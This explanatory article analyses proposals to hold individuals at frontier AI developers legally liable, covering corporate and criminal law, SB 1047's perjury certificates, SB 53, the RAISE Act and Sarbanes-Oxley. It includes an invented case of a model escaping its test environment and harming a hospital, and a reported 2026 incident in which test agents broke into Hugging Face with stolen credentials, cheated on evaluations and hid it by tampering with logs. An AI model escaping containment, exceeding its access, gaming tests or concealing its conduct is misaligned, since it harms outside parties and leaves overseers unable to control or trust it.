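# Proposals for individual legal liability of staff at frontier AI developers

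## How the law can reach a person inside a company

Individual liability means legal consequences for a named person, as distinct from their employer. In AI policy, some proposals would make founders, executives or engineers at frontier AI developers personally liable for dangerous work. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. One kind of proposal would require a senior person to sign a safety certificate under penalty of perjury, the crime of lying in a sworn statement. Another would send people to prison for reckless development.

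The law usually relies on corporate liability, under which the company bears the consequences as a legal person, and these are mostly financial. Supporters of individual liability argue that people take more care when their own savings or freedom are at stake. Critics worry that fear of liability will discourage lawful and useful work (a chilling effect) and that blame will fall on people who had little power over the decision (scapegoating). The legal rules in dispute are much older than AI. US law matters most because most of the leading developers are American, and English law provides a useful comparison.

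### The company and the people in it

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and employees. It can own property, sign contracts, defend a lawsuit and commit a crime. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, defines "person" to include a corporation "where relevant". An AI system has no such status. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has discussed granting AI systems legal personality, but it described the option as "perhaps radical" and proposed no reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. So when a model causes harm, any legal consequence has to fall on a company or a human being.

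Limited liability protects the company's owners. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large US companies, stockholders do not owe the corporation's debts unless its founding certificate provides otherwise or they are liable "by reason of their own conduct or acts". If someone buys $1,000 of shares in an AI company and its model then does a billion dollars of damage, she can lose the $1,000, but the victims cannot take her house. Founders and engineers in this field often hold shares too, but because of the exception for a stockholder's own conduct, owning stock does not protect them from liability for what they do at work.

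When a worker injures someone on the job, the employer is normally liable too, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This vicarious liability usually does not extend to other people in the company. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), an interracial couple alleged that a real estate company's salesman had kept them from buying a house because of race. They sued the salesman and the company, and later David Meyer, the company's president and only shareholder. A federal appeals court thought Meyer was liable because he had the authority to control the salesman. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a right to control an employee does not by itself make an officer or owner liable for what that employee does. It added that Congress can choose a stricter rule, and cited food and drug cases behind the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts convict managers who had the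 authority to prevent a violation and did not.

None of this shields people from liability for their own wrongs. In 1986 the Supreme Court of California considered a claim by a woman who lived in a condominium complex during a wave of break-ins. Residents had repeatedly asked the board for better lighting. She put up her own lights, the board ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her on the night she complied. She sued the directors personally for negligence, which is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order damages. The court let that claim go ahead. It held that being a director does not by itself make a person liable or immune. The plaintiff has to show that the director authorized, directed or took part in the wrong, or that the director knew or should have known of a hazard under his control and negligently failed to act.

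Under the California ruling, a director is not liable if they reasonably follow expert advice or reasonably leave a decision to a better-placed subordinate. Courts have mostly limited this kind of liability to physical injury rather than financial loss. The judges were deciding only whether the claim could proceed, so they did not find that these directors had been careless. Still, the rule about known hazards is not specific to housing.

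The same court distinguished the duty directors owe their company from the duty everyone owes strangers. Company law is lenient about breaches of the duty to the company. The Delaware Code, for example, lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors and officers from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for some breaches, though not for disloyalty or knowing violations of law. This does not protect them from claims by outsiders they have injured.

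English law is similar. The UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities C.V. and another v Ahmed and another* (2024) concerned a brother and sister whose companies had infringed trade marks. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the court ruled that neither the company's separate personality nor limited liability protects directors from liability for torts they commit themselves. But the court considered it unjust to hold a person jointly liable for merely causing a company to commit a tort if she acted in good faith and did not know the facts that made the company's act wrongful.

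In criminal law, too, people are responsible for their own actions. A manager's instruction is generally no defence. In *United States v. Rhoad* (1998), for example, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio refused to let a man on trial for falsifying pollution documents tell the jury that he was following his supervisors' orders. The company is often guilty as well. Under the US federal rule, as Weissmann and Newman describe it in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability*, a company is criminally liable if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. They think the rule is too broad and that prosecutors should have to prove that the company lacked reasonable policies to prevent the crime. Under either rule, prosecutors can charge the employee as well as the company.

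### Civil and criminal liability

Criminal cases are about punishment, while civil cases are mostly about compensation. Bill Bailey of the University of Washington explains the practical differences in UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks*. State or federal prosecutors bring criminal cases and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The defendant has a right to remain silent, and to a lawyer at public expense if she cannot afford one. In a civil case, one private party sues another and needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not. No one is jailed in a civil case unless they disobey the court's orders.

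Bailey's simplified version leaves out civil cases brought by governments, which matter for AI. Many regulatory statutes let an attorney general or an agency sue for a civil penalty, so a law that threatens large payments to the state is not necessarily a criminal law. The same event can also lead to both a criminal case and a civil one, and an acquittal does not settle the lawsuit, because the victims have less to prove.

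The choice between civil and criminal law affects people and companies differently. Courts can fine a convicted company, put it on probation, confiscate its property or bar it from some lines of business, as Doyle (2016) explains in an overview of corporate crime. Federal sentencing guidelines start from the premise that a totally corrupt corporation should lose everything it has. But a court cannot jail a company, so only individual liability can lead to prison. Prison also affects the person in a way that money may not, because an employer can often pay an employee's damages and legal costs (indemnification) but cannot serve her prison sentence.

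### States of mind

A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to generative AI and criminal law. Lawyers call the state of mind the mental element, or mens rea. The *Model Penal Code* recognizes four, from most to least blameworthy: purpose (which the Code treats as the same as "intent"), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. Proof of a more blameworthy state of mind satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so a person who meant to cause a harm can still be convicted of a crime that requires only recklessness. If a statute does not mention any state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

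A person acts with intent when her conscious aim is to cause the result. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a driver who steers at a neighbour he hates. An AI equivalent would be an engineer who plants a hidden instruction in a model to make it empty its users' bank accounts. The debate about frontier developers is mostly about people who do not intend to cause harm.

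A person acts with knowledge if they are aware that a result is practically certain, even if they do not want it. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who would prefer an empty road but sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), as reported by PPC Land in *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, describes a company that lets an AI system write to investors without any employee checking the messages first. If the system sends false statements, the employees do not know that they are false. A manager who read the messages, saw the falsehoods and let the system carry on would know.

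Avoiding knowledge of a fact only partly protects a person from liability. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes that it is not. US courts also treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of an incriminating fact, as a way of proving knowledge. A manager who suspects that the investor messages are false and orders that nobody check them is in a much worse legal position than one who never thought they might be false.

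Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the Code, the disregard must also deviate grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to establish what a company knows, gives the example of deploying a high-stakes AI system without any procedure to validate it. But to convict a person of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that they were aware of the risk. An executive who sincerely believed that another team had validated the system might be careless but not reckless.

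Negligence covers a person who should have noticed a risk but did not. The same paper describes a medical diagnosis system trained mostly on data from patients of one demographic group, at a company that never built tests of how well it worked for others. Perhaps nobody there thought about the problem, but a reasonable developer would have. Criminal negligence requires a gross failure of this sort, while in a civil case an ordinary lack of reasonable care is enough. The main difference between recklessness and negligence is whether the person noticed the risk, so a written warning can matter a great deal because it makes everyone who reads it aware of the risk.

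The law has not settled what counts as reasonable care in building a frontier model. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little if any case law, but expect courts to look at safety statutes, expert opinion and industry practice. Industry practice may not be much of a defence if the whole industry is careless, a point that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also makes. That paper discusses a formula that some scholars use, in which conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. In the classic version, B is the burden of taking the precaution. If a $1 million test would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, skipping it is negligent, because the expected loss is $10 million. The paper's version replaces that burden with the expected benefit of the activity, so developers could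 argue that the benefits of AI outweigh even very large risks. They would find it harder to defend themselves under the classic version, because it weighs one precaution at a time.

Strict liability would apply even if the developer had taken all reasonable precautions. If a model under test still wrote a computer worm that escaped and damaged machines around the world, the company would have to pay for the damage under strict liability but not under a negligence rule. US courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though judges are reluctant to add to the list. In criminal law, the *Model Penal Code* confines strict liability to minor offences called violations and to offences under other statutes where legislators plainly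 intended it.

### Four questions and an invented case

Proposals for "personal liability for AI executives" can differ in who is liable, for what conduct, with what state of mind, and with what penalty. For example, the pollution law in the *Rhoad* case applies to any person, junior or senior, who makes a false material statement in a document that the law requires. The person must know that the statement is false, but need not know that making it is a crime. The maximum penalty for a first offence is two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The California rule on directors instead makes a director liable for damages if he negligently fails to deal with a hazard under his control.

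The following invented case can be used to test such rules. A frontier AI developer is about to release a new model. An evaluation engineer, whose job is to test models for dangerous behaviour, runs it 200 times in a test environment that is supposed to have no way out to the internet. In 3 runs (1.5%) the model gets out. The engineer reports this to the head of safety, who advises delaying the release until the team understands the cause. The chief technology officer signs the safety paperwork, which describes the company's precautions as adequate. The chief executive orders the release. Some weeks later a copy of the model leaves a customer's system and disables the computers of a hospital that has never dealt with the developer, and patients come to harm.

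The 1.5% estimate rests on only three escapes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3% (the 95% confidence interval). The size of the risk also depends on whether one counts a single run or the whole release. At a rate of 1.5%, if runs after release resemble the tests and are independent of one another, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%, over 100 runs, and an escape is almost certain over 1,000. A lawyer for the chief executive would emphasize the risk of a single run, while a prosecutor would emphasize the risk of the whole release. However, most escapes might do no damage at all.

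The case leaves several facts open because which facts are decisive depends on the law. The chief technology officer may or may not have read the engineer's report before signing. The chief executive may have heard the figure of 1.5%, or only that the safety team had "some open questions". The customer may have switched off a safeguard, or someone may have jailbroken the model (tricked it into ignoring its restrictions). The developer's side could then argue that this outside act broke the chain of causation between the release and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes allowing that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers with weak safeguards could not rely on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that US courts tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and that developers' own public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to argue that it was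 not.

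## Certifying safety under penalty of perjury: California's SB 1047

In the invented release case, the chief technology officer signs paperwork that describes the company's precautions as adequate. SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, at one stage called for a similar statement, sworn to the state. The versions of the bill from April to August would have required a senior officer at each covered developer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had met the bill's safety duties. An officer who lied could have gone to prison. Wiener removed the perjury clause before the legislature's final votes, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

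### Who had to certify what

SB 1047 covered the largest AI models, chiefly those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A June amendment added the condition that this computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill's duties concerned catastrophic harms: weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and damage on the same scale caused by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human did them. Early drafts called a model's ability to enable such harm a "hazardous capability".

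The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, provided for three certificates, all to be sent to a Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modifications. If so, it avoided most of the bill's other duties but had to certify the basis for its conclusion. A developer that reached the same conclusion only after testing the finished model had to send a certificate with its test methods and results within 30 days of release. Other developers had to certify each year that they were complying with the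 safety duties, in a certificate signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer".

In the February version of the bill, only the pre-training certificate carried the penalty of perjury, and the bill did not specify who should sign it. The annual certificate had to come from an officer but had no perjury clause. The April 16 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required the officer to submit a certification "under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". It also added a perjury clause to the post-release certificate, renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption", and made seeking one optional.

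| Version (2024) | Certificate before training that a model is not hazardous | Certificate after release | Annual certificate signed by a senior officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury |
| April 8 | Perjury, with a good-faith clause | No perjury | No perjury |
| April 16 and June 5 | Perjury, with a good-faith clause | Perjury | Perjury |
| June 18 (committee text) | Abolished | Perjury | Perjury, plus an account of the officer's checks |
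| Final text, August | None | Statement of compliance, no perjury | Statement of compliance, no perjury |

The good-faith clause, which was in the bill by its second amendment on April 8, covered only mistakes about whether a model qualified as non-hazardous. A developer that made such a mistake in good faith still counted as compliant with the rules on those determinations if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other safety duties. This protected the company from the civil consequences of having skipped those duties. The clause did not cover the annual certificate or mention perjury or the person who signed. However, perjury law has its own protection for honest mistakes, which reduced the effect of this omission on the signing officer.

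The annual certificate also had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might have, the results of testing, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm. Some of the duties it covered were easy to check, such as being able to shut the model down, but others called for judgment, such as taking any other measures "reasonably necessary" to manage the risks.

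In June the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), its analysis for a hearing on June 18, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they needed to train a model to find out whether it was exempt, but could not train it until they had decided. This misread the bill, which let developers train a model without an exemption as long as they followed the safety duties. But the committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist was confusing, and it saw little sense in fully exempting some of the most powerful models. It removed the exemption, along with the good-faith clause.

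The committee kept the perjury clauses and added a requirement that the signing officer describe how she had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the testing that supported the certificate and any outside parties she had relied on.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

SB 1047 did not define a crime of its own. It created new documents to which California's existing crime of perjury would apply. Under section 118 of the state's Penal Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a person commits perjury if she makes a certification under that penalty and wilfully presents as true a material matter that she "knows to be false". The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard instruction that judges read to juries, breaks this down. For a signed certificate, the prosecution must prove that the defendant:

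1. certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law allows it;
2. wilfully stated that the information was true although she knew it was false;
3. made the false statement about something material;
4. knew that she was speaking under penalty of perjury;
5. intended to certify falsely; and
6. signed the certificate and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

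Nothing on the list concerns harm, danger or the quality of the company's engineering. An officer could commit perjury whether her model hurt no one or caused a disaster, but not if she had told the truth about it.

The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Kobrin* that the jury must decide whether a false statement was material. The defendant need not have known that it was. In court and legislative hearings, information is material if it would probably influence the outcome. The Judicial Council of California has judges adapt that definition for other settings, and no court has had to write one for an AI safety certificate. The prosecution also cannot prove that a statement was false through one witness's testimony alone. In the release case this rule would rarely matter, because the test logs would corroborate the engineer's testimony, but it would be harder to prove what the chief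 technology officer knew when she signed.

The California Penal Code's *Chapter 5. Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury* (2007) punishes perjury with two, three or four years of imprisonment. Perjury is a felony, and according to Shouse Law Group, a California defence firm, it can also lead to probation and fines. Anyone who wilfully gets another person to commit perjury faces the same punishment, so an executive could not escape it by having a subordinate sign a certificate that both knew to be false.

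Section 125 of the California Penal Code loosens the requirement of knowledge by treating an unqualified claim as a knowing falsehood if the speaker does not know it to be true. A person who swears flatly that something is true, with no idea whether it is, can therefore commit perjury. The jury instruction includes this rule, but it also provides that a defendant who actually believed her statement is not guilty, even if she was mistaken. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read section 125 as applying to people who had no real belief either way.

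### The certificate in the release case

If the committee's June text had become law before the invented company released its model, the company would have had to provide a certificate within 30 days of release and another each year. The hospital's computers went down some weeks after the release, so the damage could have happened before anyone had certified anything under penalty of perjury.

A false certification is not perjury if the person who signed it believed it was true. For example, the head of safety might tell the chief technology officer that the team has found and closed the route by which the model got out of its test environment. The chief technology officer reads the new test results, believes them, and certifies that the company's safeguards meet the bill's requirements. If the results turn out to be wrong and patients are harmed, she has not committed perjury. Her belief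 does not have to be reasonable, although jurors are less likely to accept that she held an absurd one. If she later notices the error and tries to correct the certificate, jurors could take that as a sign that she had not meant to lie.

Now suppose she hears that the engineer's report contains bad news, leaves it unopened, and certifies without qualification that no test revealed an escape. Section 125 was written for something like this. In *People v. Bass* (1959), a man convicted of perjury argued before the California Court of Appeal that he had relied on what a prescription form stated and had not knowingly sworn to anything false. The court held that the trial judge had properly rejected this account. It added that the man had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which might well be perjury. The remark is weak authority because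 the court had already accepted that he knew his statement was false, but the officer with the unopened report would still have reason to worry about it.

A careful lawyer would have her write "I am not aware of any escapes" instead. That statement is qualified and literally true, so section 125 would not help the prosecutor much. The June amendment would have made this tactic riskier by requiring the officer to describe the materials she had reviewed. If she left out the engineer's report, the regulator could see that she had not read the most important test result, and listing it without having read it would be a lie about a simple fact.

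An opinion about future risk is a different case. Suppose that the officer reads the report, discloses the three escapes in 200 runs, and estimates the chance of serious harm after release at less than 1 in 10,000. The harm at the hospital does not make her a perjurer, because she may have believed her estimate when she signed it, and the injuries would prove very little about whether she did. But if her private messages showed that she really put the chance at 1 in 10, a prosecutor could argue that she had lied about her own opinion.

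The certificate would have put most pressure on an officer who knew the facts and thought the release was too dangerous. The June text prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the officer had to certify compliance with that rule, among others. If she believed the risk was unreasonable, she could not truthfully sign. Her refusal would leave the company without a required filing, which might give her some influence over the decision. But the bill also accepted a more senior officer's signature, so the chief executive could sign instead, and he would commit no crime if he sincerely thought the risk was acceptable.

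The chief executive who orders the release but leaves the certificate to someone else is also hard to hold liable. If he persuades the chief technology officer to sign something that both know is false, he has procured perjury. If he hides the test results from her and she signs in good faith, she has not committed perjury, and the rule against procuring it does not obviously apply to him. The engineer and the head of safety sign nothing for the regulator, so neither can commit perjury in a certificate.

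### The dispute over jail for developers

Opponents of the bill often described the clause as a threat to ordinary programmers. Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Some critics used stronger language, writing of jail for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Brookings also quotes Wiener's reply to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He added that neither harms resulting from a model nor incorrect predictions about its performance were perjury.

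On this point the bill's text supports Wiener. Failing to foresee misuse could have breached the bill's safety duties, but the remedies were civil. The attorney general could seek penalties, damages and court orders. Only a false certificate could have led to prison, and where the bill specified who had to sign, it required a senior officer. A programmer who overlooked a way to misuse the model would not have sworn to anything. Even the officer would not have committed perjury if she believed what she signed.

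Critics also claimed that developers would have to prove that every possible use of a model was safe, and that any error in the proof could put them in jail. The first claim was wrong by June 5 at the latest. By then the California Legislature had replaced the requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with a requirement for "reasonable assurance", and had specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The claim was closer to the truth in February, because it is hard to exclude a possibility, even reasonably, before training the model. Even then, an officer who sincerely but wrongly believed she had done so would not have committed perjury.

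The opponents could have made a better argument than the one they spread. The officer had to swear that the company complied with duties such as taking "reasonable" safeguards, when experts disagreed about what safeguards were reasonable for a frontier model. An accountant can look up the cash balance he certifies, but a chief technology officer who certifies that her safeguards are reasonable is giving a legal opinion about an unsettled standard, and if she is conscientious she may well have doubts. Those doubts are risky under section 125, which treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as a lie. Brookings quotes the requirement that the defendant knew her statement was false, but leaves out section 125. An officer who had doubts but on balance believed that the company complied should have been acquitted, though that might not have reassured her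 much when she was deciding whether to sign.

The bill gave civil enforcement to the state attorney general, but county district attorneys prosecute most felonies in California, including perjury. Brookings acknowledges warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company. An investigation can seriously harm an executive even if it ends without charges.

The Brookings article argues that perjury is rarely charged, and convictions are even rarer, because intent is difficult to prove, but it gives no figures. If this is right, there is less reason to fear mass prosecutions, but also less reason to expect the clause to work as a deterrent. The article treats the penalty mainly as a way to impress on people that they must tell the truth, which may be the best defence of it. An executive who knows that a document is sworn may ask a few more questions before signing,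 even if nobody has ever been imprisoned over one.

### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August 2024. Nathan Calvin announced the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The amended bill replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance" and imposed no new criminal liability. Another supporters' document, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, says the only criminal penalty in earlier drafts was for intentionally lying on a business statement.

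The final text removed the Frontier Model Division but still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement to the attorney general each year, and another within 30 days of a model's first release. The officer still had to assess the harms the model could cause, estimate the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient, and describe how they had checked compliance. The bill also required annual audits by an outside firm from 2026. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and an auditor could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in it.

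The August text greatly weakened the personal consequences of a false statement. The developer would have paid the civil penalty for breaking the safety rules, which could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and $30 million. But the attorney general could collect it only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for a limit of this kind, according to Brookings. Perjury under the June text had no such condition, so an officer who hid the three escapes from the regulator would have committed a crime on the day she delivered the certificate. Under the August text, the same lie alone would not have triggered the main penalty.

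Brookings doubted that removing perjury made much difference, because convictions are rare and California already had civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Calvin also pointed to existing law on false documents. It is less clear how much that law would have added for an individual. The California Penal Code, for example, makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $25,000 fine, to falsify a material fact when the head of a state department is investigating business activities under the department's jurisdiction. That might cover an officer who lied to the attorney general's investigators after the hospital incident, but probably not a routine annual statement filed outside an investigation.

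The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the final version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, attributed the veto to his concerns about which models the bill covered. The perjury clause had been removed more than a month earlier, so the veto is weak evidence of Newsom's views on personal liability.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act punish

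Wiener tried again with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law relies more on disclosure than SB 1047 did. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while an earlier draft of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could, according to *SB 53*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

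SB 53 does not require an executive to certify compliance, under oath or otherwise. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

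SB 53 exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Requiring both makes it stricter than perjury law in one respect. If the invented company announces that its containment is sound, and its managers sincerely believe this because none of them read the test report, they have not committed perjury. But the company could owe a penalty because the statement was hardly reasonable, and the attorney general would not have to prove that anyone lied. However, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and no individual has to pay any of it.

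New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in their safety documents, and allowed civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, which the attorney general can seek from large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

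Both states therefore kept the idea of punishing lies about safety but dropped the sworn certificate from a senior officer. In the release case, the chief technology officer's signature would have no special significance under either law. The truth of the company's statements would matter instead, and her main personal legal risk would come from general laws against fraud and false filings.

### The model in financial law

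US financial law already requires executives to certify company reports personally. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact or misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition.

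Section 302 also makes the two officers certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring important information to their attention. They must have evaluated these controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, can bring civil cases over false certificates.

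Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. The same two officers must sign a second, shorter statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison, five times the longest sentence for perjury in California.

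SB 1047's certificate resembled these rules but differed in ways that would have mattered to the person signing. In section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the statement about false or missing facts is explicitly "based on" the officer's knowledge, so she does not have to vouch for things she cannot know. SB 1047's perjury clause had no such qualification, which is why section 125 of California's Penal Code was a real concern. But Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it harder for executives to benefit from ignorance, because they must certify that they have a system for finding things out. An executive who set up the reporting lines so that bad news never reached her would have trouble signing that part truthfully. The committee's June amendment to SB 1047, with its account of the materials the officer had reviewed, partly addressed the same problem.

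Financial reports are also covered by detailed accounting standards that auditors have applied for decades. Estimates and judgment still matter, but an officer who wants to know whether the company has reported its revenue properly can usually get an answer. The chief technology officer would have had no comparable rules for deciding whether three escapes in 200 runs made a release unreasonable. A certificate about AI safety is probably easier to enforce if it is limited to facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were, who saw them and whether the company followed its own protocol.

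Chief executives cannot personally check the accounts of a large company, so many have responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by asking division heads and financial controllers to certify that the figures from their own parts of the business are accurate and complete. The Act does not require these sub-certificates. They are internal documents, so a false one does not automatically violate section 906, although a subordinate who knowingly supplies false figures may be guilty of fraud or of helping someone else commit it.

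An AI developer could copy the practice by having the evaluation engineer sign for the test results and the head of safety sign that the summary for senior management was complete. This would have made it much harder for the chief technology officer in the release case to claim that nobody had told her about the escapes. A refusal to sign by the head of safety would itself be a warning. But sub-certificates also give senior executives written evidence that they relied on someone else, and a junior employee who feels unable to refuse may sign for a decision she did not make.

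## Applying existing crimes to reckless AI development

The chief executive in the release case could avoid a perjury charge by accurately certifying the three escapes to the state, and still order an unsafe release. To punish that decision, a prosecutor would need a crime concerned with danger or harm. The most plausible ones in existing law are involuntary manslaughter, reckless endangerment and computer intrusion, which apply to anyone, including founders and junior engineers.

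| Crime | Conduct | State of mind | Must harm occur? | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter (*Model Penal Code*) | Causing a death | Recklessness | Yes | 10 years |
| Negligent homicide (*Model Penal Code*) | Causing a death | Criminal negligence | Yes | 5 years |
| Involuntary manslaughter (California) | Causing a death | Criminal negligence | Yes | 4 years |
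| Reckless endangerment (*Model Penal Code*) | Conduct that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | No | 1 year |
| First-degree reckless endangerment (New York) | Creating a grave risk of death | Recklessness, with depraved indifference to human life | No | 7 years |
| Computer intrusion (federal) | Accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information | Intent to gain access | No | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |

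California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has no general crime of reckless endangerment. To bring charges over most dangerous decisions made there, a state prosecutor would have to wait until someone died or find a narrower offence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee that September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000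 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

According to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and look for information that would help with their task. OpenAI called the behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organizations. The companies described the hacks as testing accidents, and there is no sign that any employee told a model to break in.

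A manslaughter charge requires a death, and the accounts of the break-in include none. Endangerment is also a poor fit, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone was at risk of death or physical injury, and the agents were seeking information on a software company's servers. The remaining possible charge is computer intrusion.

### Why the hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The agents appear to have done this. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee to imagine replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment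 containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it supports a case against the company more than one against any person in it. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face as part of their jobs, prosecutors could have charged all of them, and the company too under the federal rule on corporate crime. Their manager would have been guilty only if she had ordered the break-in, helped with it or otherwise culpably taken part. When software does the work instead, there are no longer 700 obvious defendants, and the manager's legal position is about the same.

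A prosecutor therefore has to find a human with the required state of mind. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. An engineer might start an evaluation in what she believes is a sealed environment, and the agents might then enter another company's servers without her knowledge. She intended to run the agents, but it would be difficult to argue that she intentionally accessed those servers.

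Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent intended something, it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company.

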